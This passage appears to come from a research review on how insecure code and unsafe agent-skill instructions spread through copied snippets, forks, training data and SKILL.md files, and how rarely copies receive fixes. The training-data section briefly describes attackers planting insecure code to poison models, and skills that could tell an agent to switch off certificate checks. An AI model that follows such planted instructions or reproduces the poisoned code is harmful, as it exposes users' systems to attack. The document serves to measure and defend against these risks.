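Code that matches an insecure snippet may still be secure if important details differ. Chen and colleagues examined ten of their mixed groups and found that the secure and insecure versions differed in the values passed to a security library. In one case, the same user had posted encryption code with the insecure setting `AES/ECB` in one place and with `AES/CFB`, which the study classes as secure, in another. Fischer and colleagues guarded against this problem by requiring all constants to match. Their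 classifier could still have mislabelled the original snippet. At its test error rate, about one in ten of the snippets it labelled insecure would be secure. This matters more for the 3.4% of apps than for the 15.0%, because nobody disputes that an empty certificate check is insecure.

Finally, insecure code does harm only if it runs. Fischer and colleagues counted a match only if the method appeared in the app's call graph, a map of which methods can call which others. This check excludes code that nothing calls, but it does not show that the app ever sends sensitive data over the unprotected connection.

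Akhoundali and colleagues tested this more directly by attacking the code. They collected 40,546 candidate projects from GitHub, and an automatic scanner flagged 8,397 files in them as vulnerable. Their attack succeeded on 1,756 (39%) of the 4,489 flagged programs they could start in isolation and failed on the rest. The true number of vulnerable programs is higher, because some that would not start automatically were vulnerable when the researchers ran them by hand. Of the 15 maintainers who replied to a report in the C++ study, eight kept the vulnerable code on the grounds that it would never be exposed online. Verdi and colleagues call this assumption dangerous because someone else may reuse the code where it is exposed.

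### Repeating the studies on newer data

Stack Overflow changes constantly, so a result from 2016 or 2018 may no longer hold. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six security studies on data from 2022 or 2023 and got different results for four of them.

| Subject of the study | Original finding | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in C and C++ snippets | 11,748 weak snippets; 41.8% of those revised at least three times had improved | 30,254 weak snippets; 7.4% had improved |
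| DICOS, a tool that detects insecure snippets from their edit history | 91% of the posts it flagged were insecure | 11% |
| Insecure Python answers | 18.1% of questions had at least one | 4.9% |
| Rule violations in JavaScript snippets | Every snippet had a violation; 11.9 on average | Nine had none; 28.8 on average |
| Java and Android security snippets (Fischer and colleagues, 2017) | Labels for snippets from 2016 | Nine insecure snippets corrected by 2023 |
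| Follow-up study on recommending safer Java code | Labels for snippets from 2018 | Eight labels changed by 2023 |

Python answers look safer than before, while C and C++ answers look worse. Jallow and Bugiel attribute the differences to users adding new snippets and editing old ones at rates that vary by programming language. They recommend treating any single result as one point in a time series.

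That explanation is probably right in part, but the tools changed as well. For the C and C++ study, Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the scanner and had to drop a filter that was no longer available. With DICOS, they could not reproduce the published results even on the original data. The tool flagged 26,550 posts as insecure, compared with the 12,458 its creators had reported. Changes on Stack Overflow alone therefore can't explain the fall from 91% to 11%.

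They could not rerun the 2017 Android study either, because some of its software no longer works and the classifier was never published, so they checked what had happened to the labelled snippets. They found the original posts for 2,370 of the 4,019 snippets, including 687 that Fischer and colleagues had labelled insecure. Over seven years, users had corrected nine of those 687, or 1.3%. The number of answers on related topics had grown by 88%, so there are probably more insecure snippets on the site now than in 2016.

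Jallow and Bugiel did not look at the apps again, so we do not know whether 15.0% would still match. They also did not repeat the C++ study by Verdi and colleagues or the study of duplicated snippets. Because results changed in similar studies, the percentages from those two may no longer apply. But the 2017 labels were still largely accurate, which suggests that insecure code can remain available for copying many years after experts identify it.

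### Vulnerable code in training data

Many developers now ask an AI model their programming questions instead of going to Stack Overflow. These models were trained on public code, so an insecure snippet can reach a developer who has never seen the page it came from.

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, examined the about 583 million distinct file versions in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models. They looked up each version's content hash in an archive of nearly all public repositories to see whether anybody had later changed the file. A newer version existed for 17% of them, and 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes, judging by their commit messages. Around 3% of the collection was therefore code that somebody had already fixed elsewhere. A much smaller edition, with near-duplicates and low-quality files removed, still contained code affected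 by 6,947 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

Vulnerable training data does not necessarily lead to vulnerable output, so Akhoundali and colleagues tested the output directly. They asked several chatbots for a simple file server, ten times each, and 76 of the 80 programs had the `../` flaw. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 still had it. The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and several modes of Copilot, which are far behind the models available in late 2026, so these rates should not be applied to current assistants.

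It is also unclear how much of this was copying. The authors conclude that the models learned the flaw from public code, which is plausible given how often it appears there. But the insecure version is also the simplest way to write the program, and a model might produce it without memorising any particular example. The same doubt applies to encryption code. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), models asked for a function using the AES cipher write code with ECB mode and fixed keys, two of the faults Fischer and colleagues found on Stack Overflow. Verbatim copying does occur, though. *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes earlier research in which GitHub Copilot reproduced email addresses and passwords from public files.

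Attackers can also use this route by publishing insecure code in the hope that it ends up in training data. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) cites evidence that a small amount of planted code can make a model noticeably more likely to write vulnerable programs. Model developers may filter out known malicious patterns, but this would not catch insecure code that most programmers still think is safe.

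An assistant also reads code in the project it is editing or in a skill it has loaded. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, tested whether models pick up flaws this way. The researchers took 200 functions with 75 types of weakness and gave models either the vulnerable version or the repaired one. Models given the vulnerable version did not reproduce the flaw more often than those given the repaired one. But each model was given only one example and no instruction to imitate the flaw. The experiment did not test whether models would follow a direct instruction in a skill, such as one to switch off certificate checks.

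Insecure code that a model reproduces is even harder to trace than an ordinary copy. Jahanshahi and Mockus describe this as a kind of copying that obscures where the code came from. A developer who pastes from Stack Overflow can link to the post, as the developers in the C++ study did, but one who accepts a model's suggestion usually has no source to link to.

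## Checking whether security fixes reach copied files and forks

A file copied whole is much easier to trace than a pasted snippet or a model's suggestion, because an unedited copy still has the original's content hash. Researchers can therefore search public repositories for a known vulnerable file and check whether the repaired version ever replaced it. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) did this for nearly all public code. It found that projects eventually repaired between 47.3% and 83.7% of vulnerable copies, but could not narrow the range further. Projects that changed the vulnerable file typically did so about 21 months after the original fix.

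### Matching files by their bytes

The researchers used World of Code, an archive of nearly all public repositories that links each distinct version of a file to every commit and project containing it. They first listed the versions that occurred in more than one project, which numbered about 2.2 billion, or 7.4% of the archive. Then they drew a random 0.1% of all commits and counted a commit as copying if it added a listed version that already existed elsewhere. After merging near-duplicate commits that recorded the same change, they had 690,500 copy events.

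Exact matching works on billions of files, but it finds only unchanged copies, as Jahanshahi and Mockus (2024) note in *Dataset*. It would miss a copied SKILL.md file if someone had changed only the skill's name.

Files can also match exactly without copying, since tools generate identical files and many projects start from the same defaults. He and colleagues used a language model to sort the events by type, and it put 28.9% in a category for coincidences and generated files. In a sample of 257 commits, the model's labels matched human reviewers' labels 82.4% of the time.

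### How old copied files are

Half of the copied material was at least 155 days old when copied, and 38.5% was more than a year old. He et al. measured age from the date each exact version first appeared anywhere. If a commit copied several files, they checked up to ten and used the newest.

These figures cover all 690,500 events, including the 28.9% that were probably not copies. A file's age also doesn't establish whether it is out of date. A file that its author last changed two years ago may still be the current version, and an outdated file that somebody reformatted last week looks new. The figures show that people often copy old files, but not how often a newer version was available.

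The median age was 7 days for updates passed between a project and its forks, 107 days for vendored libraries (third-party code placed in a project's own repository) and 229 days for project templates. Configuration files, which are probably the type of copy most similar to rules files, had a median age of 91 days, and 31.2% were more than a year old.

The largest difference was between copies with and without a link to a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it enters the project. Copies with a link had a median age of 2.0 days, compared with 175.4 days for those without, but only 4.8% of copy events had a link. He et al. cite this difference to support a tool that would record a file's source when a developer commits it or opens a pull request.

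The association between pull requests and fresher copies doesn't establish that review keeps copies fresh, though a reviewer may sometimes ask for a newer version. Projects that use pull requests may also be more active and better staffed, and would then keep up with their sources anyway. Freshness also varies with the reason for copying. Among commits that explained why the developer had copied something, those that embedded a library had a median age of 5 days and 38.1% had a pull request, compared with 45 days and 7.5% for those that carried changes between related projects. A developer rushing to bring in yesterday's fix will have a fresh file whether or not anybody reviews it. A commit can also have a linked pull request without a second person having read the change. These associations are all observational, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A proper test would compare similar copies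 in similar projects, ideally with review assigned at random.

### Copies of known vulnerable files

*The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2022) studies "orphan vulnerabilities", flaws that survive in copies after being fixed at the source. The old command in react-modernization is much the same problem, but in an instruction instead of code.

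A 0.1% sample contains too few of these cases to study, so He and colleagues searched the whole archive for them separately. They started from an existing data set of commits that fixed 15,732 CVEs, which includes each changed file as it was before and after the fix. They then looked for every commit that had copied a "before" version into another project and found 17,314. This count comes from the whole archive, while the 690,500 figure comes from a small sample, so dividing one by the other would not give the share of copies that are vulnerable.

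Vendored libraries accounted for 88% of the commits (15,163 of 17,314), and updates between forks accounted for another 10%. Of the commits with a severity score, 80.2% involved a flaw rated high or critical.

The 88% probably depends partly on the search having started from CVEs. These tend to cover well-known software, so the search will find copied libraries more easily than code from small projects. He and colleagues acknowledge that their data over-represent security-sensitive projects and leave out vulnerabilities with no identifiable fixing commit. An unsafe line in a skill may never get a CVE, and this search would then miss it no matter how many copies existed.

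The total of 17,314 could be too high, because some of the roughly seven changed files per CVE in the data set may be tests or documentation that the developer edited in the same commit. It could also be too low, because the search covered only the version immediately before each fix and so missed copies of older versions with the same flaw, which have different hashes. Reid, Eng and colleagues had earlier built tools that also look for a vulnerable file's previous revisions (*Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage*, 2021).

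### Repaired or only edited

He and colleagues then checked what later happened to each vulnerable copy, using a strict test and a lenient one.

| Type of copy | Vulnerable copies | Project later had the exact fixed file | Project at least edited the vulnerable version away | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendored library | 15,163 | 44.2% | 83.3% | 677 days |
| Update between forks | 1,751 | 70.8% | 86.5% | 508 days |
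| Other | 400 | 62.8% | 84.5% | 267 days |
| All | 17,314 | 47.3% | 83.7% | 640 days |

The strict test counts a project as fixed only if the exact fixed file later appears in it. This gives a lower bound on the number of fixed projects, because the test would miss a project that corrected the faulty lines by hand or skipped to a later release that included the fix.

The lenient test gives an upper bound on repairs, because nobody can repair a file without changing it. But people also change files for other reasons. The bunx edit to react-modernization, for example, would pass the lenient test without making the skill safer.

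The true share of repaired copies is therefore between 47.3% and 83.7%, depending on how many of 6,298 uncertain cases removed the flaw. In those cases, the project replaced the vulnerable version with something other than the exact fixed file, and the data do not show whether the flaw was still there. The researchers found no edit in another 2,827 cases, or 16.3%.

The gap between the two limits is widest for vendored libraries. One possible reason is that developers often vendor a library to change it. In 70% of the commits that explained the vendoring, the reason was that the original was broken, slow to change or unresponsive. In only 11%, the reason was offline availability or something similar. A developer who has changed a library would lose those changes by replacing the file with the official fixed version.

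The median delay of 640 days covers only the 13,585 copies with known dates for both the original fix and the later edit. It leaves out copies that nobody ever changed and counts the first edit even if that edit did not remove the flaw, so it understates the wait for a real repair. But the delay runs from the date of the original fix, so if somebody copied the old version a year after the fix, that year counts as well.

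It is also hard to tell how much of the delay is due to copying, because the study by He and colleagues did not compare these projects with others that had declared the same libraries as dependencies. Declared dependencies go out of date too. The study cites earlier research in which 81.5% of systems had not updated vulnerable dependencies.

Some organisations fix shared code much faster. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of popular client applications, examined 80 vulnerabilities in code that two applications shared. The median time between the two applications' patches was 11 days, and the longest was 118. Popular applications probably have staff who watch for such flaws, which a small project with a vendored file may lack.

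### PointCloudLibrary and GDAL

PointCloudLibrary, a project for processing three-dimensional scans, contained code copied from the compression library zlib. The maintainers of zlib fixed a vulnerability in that code (CVE-2016-9840), but the copy stayed unpatched for almost nine years. In March 2025 a contributor submitted a pull request explaining that the code came from zlib and lacked the fix. The project's dependency list did not include zlib, so a scanner relying on that list could not have connected the project with the CVE. The contributor called the vulnerability "potential", and He and colleagues do not report whether it was exploitable through PointCloudLibrary.

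GDAL, a widely used library for reading and converting map data, did much better. It includes a copy of LibTIFF, which handles a common image format, and its maintainers updated that copy three days after LibTIFF fixed a CVE. The fix still took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL.

Copying explains only part of this delay. GDAL's maintainers had the fix in their copy of LibTIFF after three days, so most of the delay came later, and a fix to GDAL's own code would also have had to wait for a release. He et al. attribute the whole delay to copying. They argue that if LibTIFF had been a declared dependency, an update tool would have proposed the new version on the first day. Users could then have updated LibTIFF without waiting for GDAL.

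GDAL updated its copy quickly. He and colleagues also identified 65 possible cases of projects distributed through package collections copying a vulnerable file. None of these projects had adopted the exact fixed file, and only seven had made a change that could plausibly have removed the flaw.

### Copies that dependency tools miss

A package can also contain another package's code without declaring it as a dependency. Wyss, De Carli and Davidson found 6,292 such packages on npm, in a study cited by He and colleagues. Of these, 207 (3.3%) had known vulnerabilities that npm's audit command could not detect, because it checks only declared dependencies. Most of the others had no known vulnerability, but their users would get no warning if someone discovered one.

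In *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) estimated how much copying a dependency tool could reveal. They examined 57,341 pairs of projects in which one had copied files from the other. The copying project had at some point imported a package that the source project provided in only 1,396 pairs (2.43%).

He and colleagues repeat the 2.43% as if it applied to copying in general, but the sample included only pairs with at least ten copied files and a high risk of breaching a licence. The researchers also deliberately over-sampled some rare licence combinations, and they could have missed packages that a program loads only while running. A low figure is still unsurprising, because a developer who has copied the files usually doesn't need to declare the package as well. Whatever the exact percentage, someone looking for copies of a file will find very few of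 them in lists of dependencies.

Developers seem open to alternatives to copying. In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) surveyed 374 developers who had copied code or written code that others copied. Respondents were generally not worried about bugs in the code they copied, but they were willing to use a package manager for it if one were available.

### Fixes that do not reach forks

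A fork shares its early history with the original, so researchers can tell whether it includes a particular fix even if both projects have since changed the file. In *Did You Forkget It?* (2025), Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues did this across Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. They started from the commit that introduced a vulnerability and followed the history forward through every project that contained that commit. They marked each later commit as unpatched unless it was the fix or descended from it.

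PANDA, a tool for analysing programs, began as a fork of the machine emulator QEMU and has developed separately for over a decade. QEMU's developers later fixed a vulnerability that predated the split, but PANDA's developers never applied the fix. The vulnerability database listed only QEMU's commits, so anybody who looked up a recent version of PANDA would have found no warning.

Lefeuvre and colleagues started from 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities and found 1.7 million forks whose latest version appeared to lack at least one fix. Most of these forks probably have few users, since only 1,364 had more than 100 stars and more than ten forks of their own. Many popular forks had also changed too much for a missing fix to be meaningful. The researchers filtered for popular, recently active forks and severe vulnerabilities, which left 1,040 pairs of a fork and a vulnerability. In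 454 of these pairs, the fork no longer had all the files that the fix had changed.

They checked 195 combinations by hand and found no equivalent fix in 135, or 69%. One fork accounted for 100 of the 195. Without an extra step to recognise fixes that developers had carried over individually, the share would have been 41%. Neither percentage can be applied to the 1.7 million, most of which are much less active projects. The researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws. Maintainers replied in 13 cases and confirmed nine.

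Lefeuvre and colleagues also had to discard 143 of 347 vulnerabilities because of poor data. Often the recorded "fix" was an entire release containing many unrelated changes. The study by He and colleagues used a different data set, but similar errors there would make some harmless files look vulnerable.

Ramkisoen, Businge and colleagues compared code directly in *PaReco*. They studied 182 pairs of projects, each made up of an original and a fork that were both still active but had stopped exchanging changes at least six months earlier. For each bug fix in one project, their tool checked whether the other still had the faulty lines. Forks had missed 957 of the originals' fixes, had 1,062 in some form, and had 92 only in part. These counts include bug fixes of every kind, and one of the missed fixes only removed a compiler warning.

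The missed and partial fixes had been available for a median of 27 weeks by the latest commit of the project that lacked them. He and colleagues call this the median patch lag, but it does not measure how long forks take to adopt a fix, because none of these projects had fully adopted the fix. The eventual delay would be longer, and some may never have adopted it. The researchers had also chosen pairs that no longer exchanged changes, so the result does not describe forks that update regularly. Developers often have to adapt a fix before they can use it, so *MOVis* (Delgado Cervantes, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) has since introduced a viewer that shows the fixed and faulty code side by side.

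Forks that do update can do so quickly. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,820 active forks of popular GitHub projects, each with at least ten stars and 100 commits of its own. It followed 33,767 commits from their creation, through acceptance by the original project, to their arrival in the last fork that took them. This took a median of 3.17 days, but more than about 50 days for a tenth of the commits. Waiting for forks to pull in the change accounted for 72.9% of the total delay.

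The 72.9% is less alarming than it sounds because it is a share of what was usually a short time. The measurement ended with the last fork that adopted a commit, so it left out the more serious problem of forks that never did. The 3.17 days covers only changes that arrived, so it doesn't contradict the 27 weeks for changes that had not.

A fix can also start in a fork and never reach the original. Zhu and colleagues searched for useful changes made in one fork but missing from the original or its other forks. They checked 153 security-related cases by hand and confirmed 83 as potential vulnerabilities, although some concerned build settings or test configuration. Their software had already selected these cases as likely omissions, so 83 out of 153 is not the rate for forks in general. Even so, responders shouldn't assume the original is the safest version.

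Sometimes nobody maintains the fork that most people use. A flaw known as TARmageddon affected several related libraries for unpacking tar archives. It could let an attacker smuggle extra files into an archive and in some cases run code. The original library was async-tar, but the most widely used was a fork called tokio-tar, which its maintainers had effectively abandoned. Tokio-tar had no patched version, so its users had to find out that maintenance had stopped and move to another fork, astral-tokio-tar, which had the fix.

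## Measuring how skills and rules files are copied and updated

The skill format is new, so studies of copied skills cover only months, a much shorter history than is available for copied code. Two of these studies, using different methods, suggest that only about one in five copies incorporates a later change to its source. The available studies of rules files include no comparable figure.

### Counting the copies

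In July 2026, Destefanis and colleagues collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories for their data set, GitSkills. Of these files, 50.5% were byte-for-byte duplicates. This figure excludes one file from each group of identical files as the original, so the share of files that match at least one other file in the collection is higher.

GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the researchers searched by file size and kept splitting any size range with more than 1,000 results until they could retrieve every file in it. GitHub's estimate of the total number of files, about 349,000, was far too low.

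The count of 3.8 million is a lower bound because the collection has no private repositories and GitHub's search covers only default branches, files under 384 KB and recently active repositories. The search also leaves out forks unless they have more stars than the original, which is rare. Most of the 237 repositories that referred to react-codeshift were forks, so a collection made this way would probably have missed most of them. GitSkills also counts a copy with a single changed character as a new skill.

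### Reconstructing who copied from whom

GitSkills shows which repositories held a skill in July 2026, but not which of them had it first. Seddik recovered the order by cloning the repositories and reading the history of every SKILL.md file, leaving out forks and anything first committed before October 2025. Seddik counts a repository as adopting a skill on the date of its first commit that contains the skill. Mirrors and re-uploaded forks can contain commits older than the repository itself, so Seddik never dates an adoption before the repository was created.

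The result is a network of 2,193,119 adoptions, including each skill's first appearance in a repository. The data contain 1,612,846 distinct texts, so probably about three-quarters of the adoptions are first appearances and a quarter are exact copies in another repository. That share of exact copies is well below the 50.5% in GitSkills. Some of the gap may come from the files Seddik excluded, but it also suggests that many repositories hold the same file several times, for example in one folder for each agent. Counting files will therefore make an unsafe skill look more widespread than counting the repositories that hold it.

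Git records when a repository gained a file, but not where the file came from. Seddik infers the source from the files added in the same commit. If a commit adds at least ten SKILL.md files, and one earlier repository held at least half of the ones that already existed elsewhere, Seddik counts the commit as a copy event and that repository as its source. Suppose a commit adds 40 skills, 30 of which already existed elsewhere, and one earlier repository had 20 of those 30. Seddik treats that repository as the source of those 20 and counts the remaining 20 skills in the commit as individual adoptions.

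The rule cannot identify a source when a developer copies nine or fewer skills. When several repositories hold the same skills, it selects the one with the most of them, usually a catalog, even if the developer copied from somewhere else. It matched the source recorded by skill installers in only 26.7% of the cases compared. The network therefore shows which repositories distribute skills more reliably than it shows who wrote them.

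### Catalogs and other sources

Most repositories (64.2%) share no skill with any other. The rest form communities around topics, and 50 of these communities have at least 100 repositories. Developers in these communities mostly import whole collections of skills. They copy ten or more at once, or hundreds, far more often than they copy just one.

This comparison counts each skill as one adoption, which gives a lot of weight to a few decisions. A developer who imports 500 skills in one commit counts as much as 500 developers who each chose one. Because of bulk imports, many people who have an unsafe skill probably never chose it individually and may not know they have it. In a separate set of 138,133 distinct skills, *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 17,284 in one repository, while 47.0% of repositories held just one skill.

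A few repositories are the source of almost all the copies that Seddik could trace. The study describes this imbalance with a number *k*, the dispersion parameter of a negative binomial distribution, which is lower when fewer sources account for more of the copying. Its value here is 0.086. To see what that means, suppose each adoption led to one further copy on average. If copies were spread at random, 37% of adoptions would lead to none. With *k* at 0.086, the share that lead to none is

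(1 + 1/*k*)^(−*k*) ≈ 80%.

Most unsafe skills will therefore not spread, but one that enters a repository others copy from can spread widely. A skill called web-design-guidelines reached 972 repositories through up to 12 generations of copies.

GitHub stars are almost useless for identifying the important sources. A language model labeled most of the top sources without stars as ordinary software projects, so a list of well-known catalogs would not include them. Looking at which repositories hold the most widely shared skills today is also misleading. Seddik listed the 20 repositories that seemed to be the largest sources in a snapshot, then credited each repository only with skills it had held first. Only seven of the 20 stayed in the top 20, and the others turned out to be late adopters.

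### How often copies follow their source

Seddik found that 20.9% of skill copies picked up a later edit to their source. The paper's abstract describes copies as almost never changing with their source, which is too strong when about one in five did. Its conclusion that security fixes rarely reach copies is a reasonable inference, but the 20.9% covers edits of every kind, and people may adopt security fixes more readily than wording changes.

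A stricter measure is whether a change reaches every copy. For each week, Seddik grouped the repositories that held exactly the same version of a skill, and called a change consistent if they all moved to the same next version. Only 11.1% of changes were consistent, regardless of how long Seddik allowed for the other repositories to catch up.

A change counts as inconsistent if even one repository doesn't adopt it. If a source had three copies and each had an independent 20.9% chance of adopting a change, all three would do so less than 1% of the time. The observed figure is higher, at 11.1%, probably because many groups are small or have a single owner. The measure also counts local changes as inconsistent, such as a translation into Japanese that nobody else has a reason to copy. The 20.9% is therefore the better guide to whether a copy will adopt a correction.

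When the copies all had one owner, the odds of a consistent change were 3.32 times as high, after controlling for group size, platform and content. This would raise a 5% chance to about 15%. Groups with several owners had almost no consistent changes. The likely reason is that an owner knows about their own copies and can update them together.

Measuring the follow rate from a snapshot gives a figure that is much too low. Suppose an author edits a skill in April. One developer copied the old version in March and updated it in May, and another first copied the skill in May, after the edit. By July, both repositories hold the same file, and only the history shows that one of them once had the old version. Copies that never changed are still easy to recognise in a snapshot, but most copies that were updated look like new ones. Seddik estimates that a snapshot understates the follow rate by a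 factor of 3.3, so a rate of 20.9% would appear as about 6%.

Seddik also contrasts the 20.9% with the 47% to 84% of vulnerable code files that projects repaired in the study by He and colleagues. The real difference is probably smaller, because the code figures cover only security fixes and the projects had much more time to apply them. The median delay in applying those fixes was about twice as long as the skill format had existed when the skill data ended, so some of the skill copies that had not been updated by then may still be.

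### New commands in updated copies

Updating a copy to match its source does not always make it safer. Seddik found that modified copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. The increase came from owners replacing their copy with another version of the skill. Owners' own edits added and removed this ability about equally often.

A developer who carefully reviewed a skill when first copying it may therefore receive new commands in a later version. The increase is a reason to compare the two versions before accepting an update, and to keep security fixes separate from other changes so that people can check them quickly. It is not evidence of attacks, because authors often add commands to make a skill more useful.

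### Registry skills in ordinary projects

Bulk copying dominates Seddik's network, so the network may not represent developers who choose a skill for a particular project. Gao and colleagues studied these developers more directly. They took 18,463 skills with at least 20 installations each from the registry skills.sh, and 23,199 skills that developers kept alongside the code in 5,876 GitHub projects. They excluded forks, projects with fewer than ten stars, and repositories that appeared to be catalogs, including any with more than 18 skills.

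To find copies, the study looked for a registry skill and a project skill with the same name, then scored how much text the two had in common. It accepted even a low score as evidence of reuse. This seems to have worked, since two researchers judged 28 of 30 of the weakest accepted matches to be genuine and found no copies among the 30 rejected pairs they checked. The method misses renamed copies. It also assumes that skills move from the registry into projects, although some may have gone the other way.

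The final sample had 2,462 copies of skills for software engineering. Developers added 1,841 of them almost word for word and altered the other 621 when adding them. As of May 2026, developers had made no local changes to 1,295 of the 2,462 copies (53%) since adopting them.

For 59.8% of those 1,295 copies, the registry's version had not changed since the developer copied it, so the copy was not out of date. The other 40.2% had missed at least one update. Another 689 copies had been changed locally and had a source that had also changed. Of these, 429 had diverged from the source instead of taking up its new text.

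These figures allow a rough check on the 20.9%. About 521 of the unchanged copies and 689 of the changed ones, some 1,210 in all, had a source that was later updated. Only 260 of these, or 21%, still closely matched the source after it changed. The close agreement must be partly luck. Gao and colleagues treated texts as matching if they were at least 99% similar, so a copy could lack a small correction and still count as a match. The test might not detect a one-line fix such as replacing `npx react-codeshift`. Still, the two studies used different methods and mostly different kinds of repositories, and neither gives a reason to expect that most copies will be updated when their source is.

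Developers who altered a skill while copying it sometimes made the copy harder to trace. In 33 of 188 altered copies that Gao and colleagues read closely, developers had changed information about origin or distribution. Licences and statements of authorship were the only content that developers often deleted. They rarely changed the instructions for handling failures or dealing with the user, so mistakes in those parts are likely to remain in edited copies.

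### How sources and forks change

The chance of getting an outdated copy also depends on when authors revise their skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the histories of 84,200 skills up to April 2026. It found that 83.1% of successive changes came within a week of each other and only 6.0% were more than a month apart. The paper suggests that developers adjust a skill quickly in response to early use and then leave it alone. If so, someone who copies a skill soon after publication will often get a version that its author is about to replace.

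Of these skills, 58.5% changed fewer than five times after creation. The typical skill probably changes even less, because Huang and colleagues included only skills with more than three commits, which excludes any that an author published once and then abandoned.

The researchers also examined 876 commits meant to improve security. They ran two scanners on each skill before and after the commit and counted the serious warnings.

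| Scanner | Fewer serious warnings | No change | More serious warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 15.2% | 72.3% | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 10.8% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between what developers intend and what they achieve. Scanners are a poor way to measure this gap, though it may exist. A scanner that does not flag an invented package name will not detect an improvement when the author replaces it. The results support checking a fix directly, since neither a commit message that mentions security nor an unchanged scanner result shows whether the problem is gone.

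*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined changes to forks, starting from 67,264 forks of six very popular skill repositories. In about 90% of these, the last push came no more than five minutes after the fork was created, so their owners had probably neither adapted nor updated the skills. Some people fork a repository only to bookmark it, so an old fork is not necessarily in use.

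In the remaining forks, Wu and colleagues found 1,126 cases where someone had changed an existing skill. The most common change, in 18.2% of cases, was to the skill's metadata, usually the description that determines when an agent loads it. Developers translated text in 11.5% of cases and adapted the skill to a different tool or agent in another 11.5%. One repository, obra/superpowers, supplied 61.6% of the cases, so the percentages may reflect the habits of its users.

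In 209 cases (18.6%), the new text matched a pattern associated with security risks, most often a reference to files that may contain credentials. Nearly three-quarters of the matching lines were in SKILL.md or other documentation and only 18.1% were in scripts, so a reviewer who reads only the code would miss most of them.

However, the 18.6% overstates the danger. Wu and colleagues used text patterns designed for program code, and they describe a match as something to review, not a confirmed risk. Even a new line forbidding the agent to open a credentials file could match. Seddik compared such adaptations with the exact version each developer had copied and found that most of the sensitive lines replaced others of the same kind. The percentage also covers only forks with a changed skill, and 209 is about 0.3% of all 67,264 forks.

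Commit messages are an unreliable way to find these changes. In a sample of 277 cases, they mentioned an average of 63.4% of the types of change that Wu and colleagues found in the files.

### What is known about rules files

There is much less evidence on copied rules files. The best measurement comes from *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), which surveyed 22,854 active GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars. In October 2026, 6,006 of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) analysed Cursor rules from 401 mostly well-known projects. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) collected 12,110 files in Cursor's older format, mainly from small projects with a single maintainer.

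| Study | Shared text | Changed after creation |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | 3.4% shared a paragraph with at least two other owners; 1.0% were near-duplicates of another owner's text | 81.8% |
| Jiang and Nam | 28.7% of lines were duplicates | 75% of the projects with a standard rules folder |
| Sun and colleagues | No figure | 32.7% |

The first two rows differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. Zarzycki looked for identical paragraphs of at least 80 characters, whereas Jiang and Nam counted single lines. Two people can easily write the same short rule independently, such as one telling the agent to follow existing patterns. But Jiang and Nam found real copying too, from the documentation of software the projects depended on and from public collections of template rules. Their figure leaves out some of the most obvious cases of copying because they first removed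 projects whose rules were empty or exact duplicates.

Copying whole files seems much less common for rules files than for skills, perhaps because one project's rules are of little use in another. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Zarzycki studied only popular projects, whose maintainers may be more likely to write their own rules. The search also could not detect text copied from outside the survey unless at least two other owners in the survey had copied it too.

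Projects can also get the same text from a program. In Zarzycki's survey, 15.8% of the texts showed signs of being drafted by an automatic command, usually Claude Code's. In 1.6%, a different tool had inserted a block of text. The development server of the web framework Next.js did this in 44 projects. If such a program wrote an unsafe instruction, the instruction could appear in many projects that had never copied from each other. Correcting the existing files would not be enough, because the program would keep writing the instruction into new ones until it was fixed too.

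The last column of the table mostly reflects the kind of project. Popular projects revise their rules files often, and small ones usually leave them unchanged. Of the files that Sun and colleagues collected, 95.8% had only ever had one contributor. But a project can edit its rules every week and never change an unsafe line that it copied. None of the three studies matched copied rules to their source and followed both over time, so the one-in-five figure for skills may not apply to copied rules.

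## Estimating how far an unsafe instruction will spread

A responder who has found an unsafe instruction in a few dozen repositories will want to know whether that number is rising and whether correcting the source will bring it down. Nobody has yet measured either for a flaw in a skill, but the responder can make a rough estimate from how often people copy the unsafe version and how often owners repair their copies.

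### Growth and repair

Let *U* be the number of unsafe copies, leaving out the source. Each copy gives rise to *c* new unsafe copies a day on average, and its owner has a probability *r* of repairing it on any given day. As long as the source still has the flaw, people also copy it from there, at *s* copies a day. The daily change in *U* is then

*s* + (*c* − *r*)*U*.

Correcting the source sets *s* to zero but leaves *c* and *r* as they were. If *U*₀ copies exist on the day of the correction, the number after *t* days is

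*U*(*t*) = *U*₀ e^((*c* − *r*)*t*).

The number grows if *c* is greater than *r* and shrinks if *c* is smaller. A flaw can therefore keep spreading after its author fixes the original, because people are still copying the copies.

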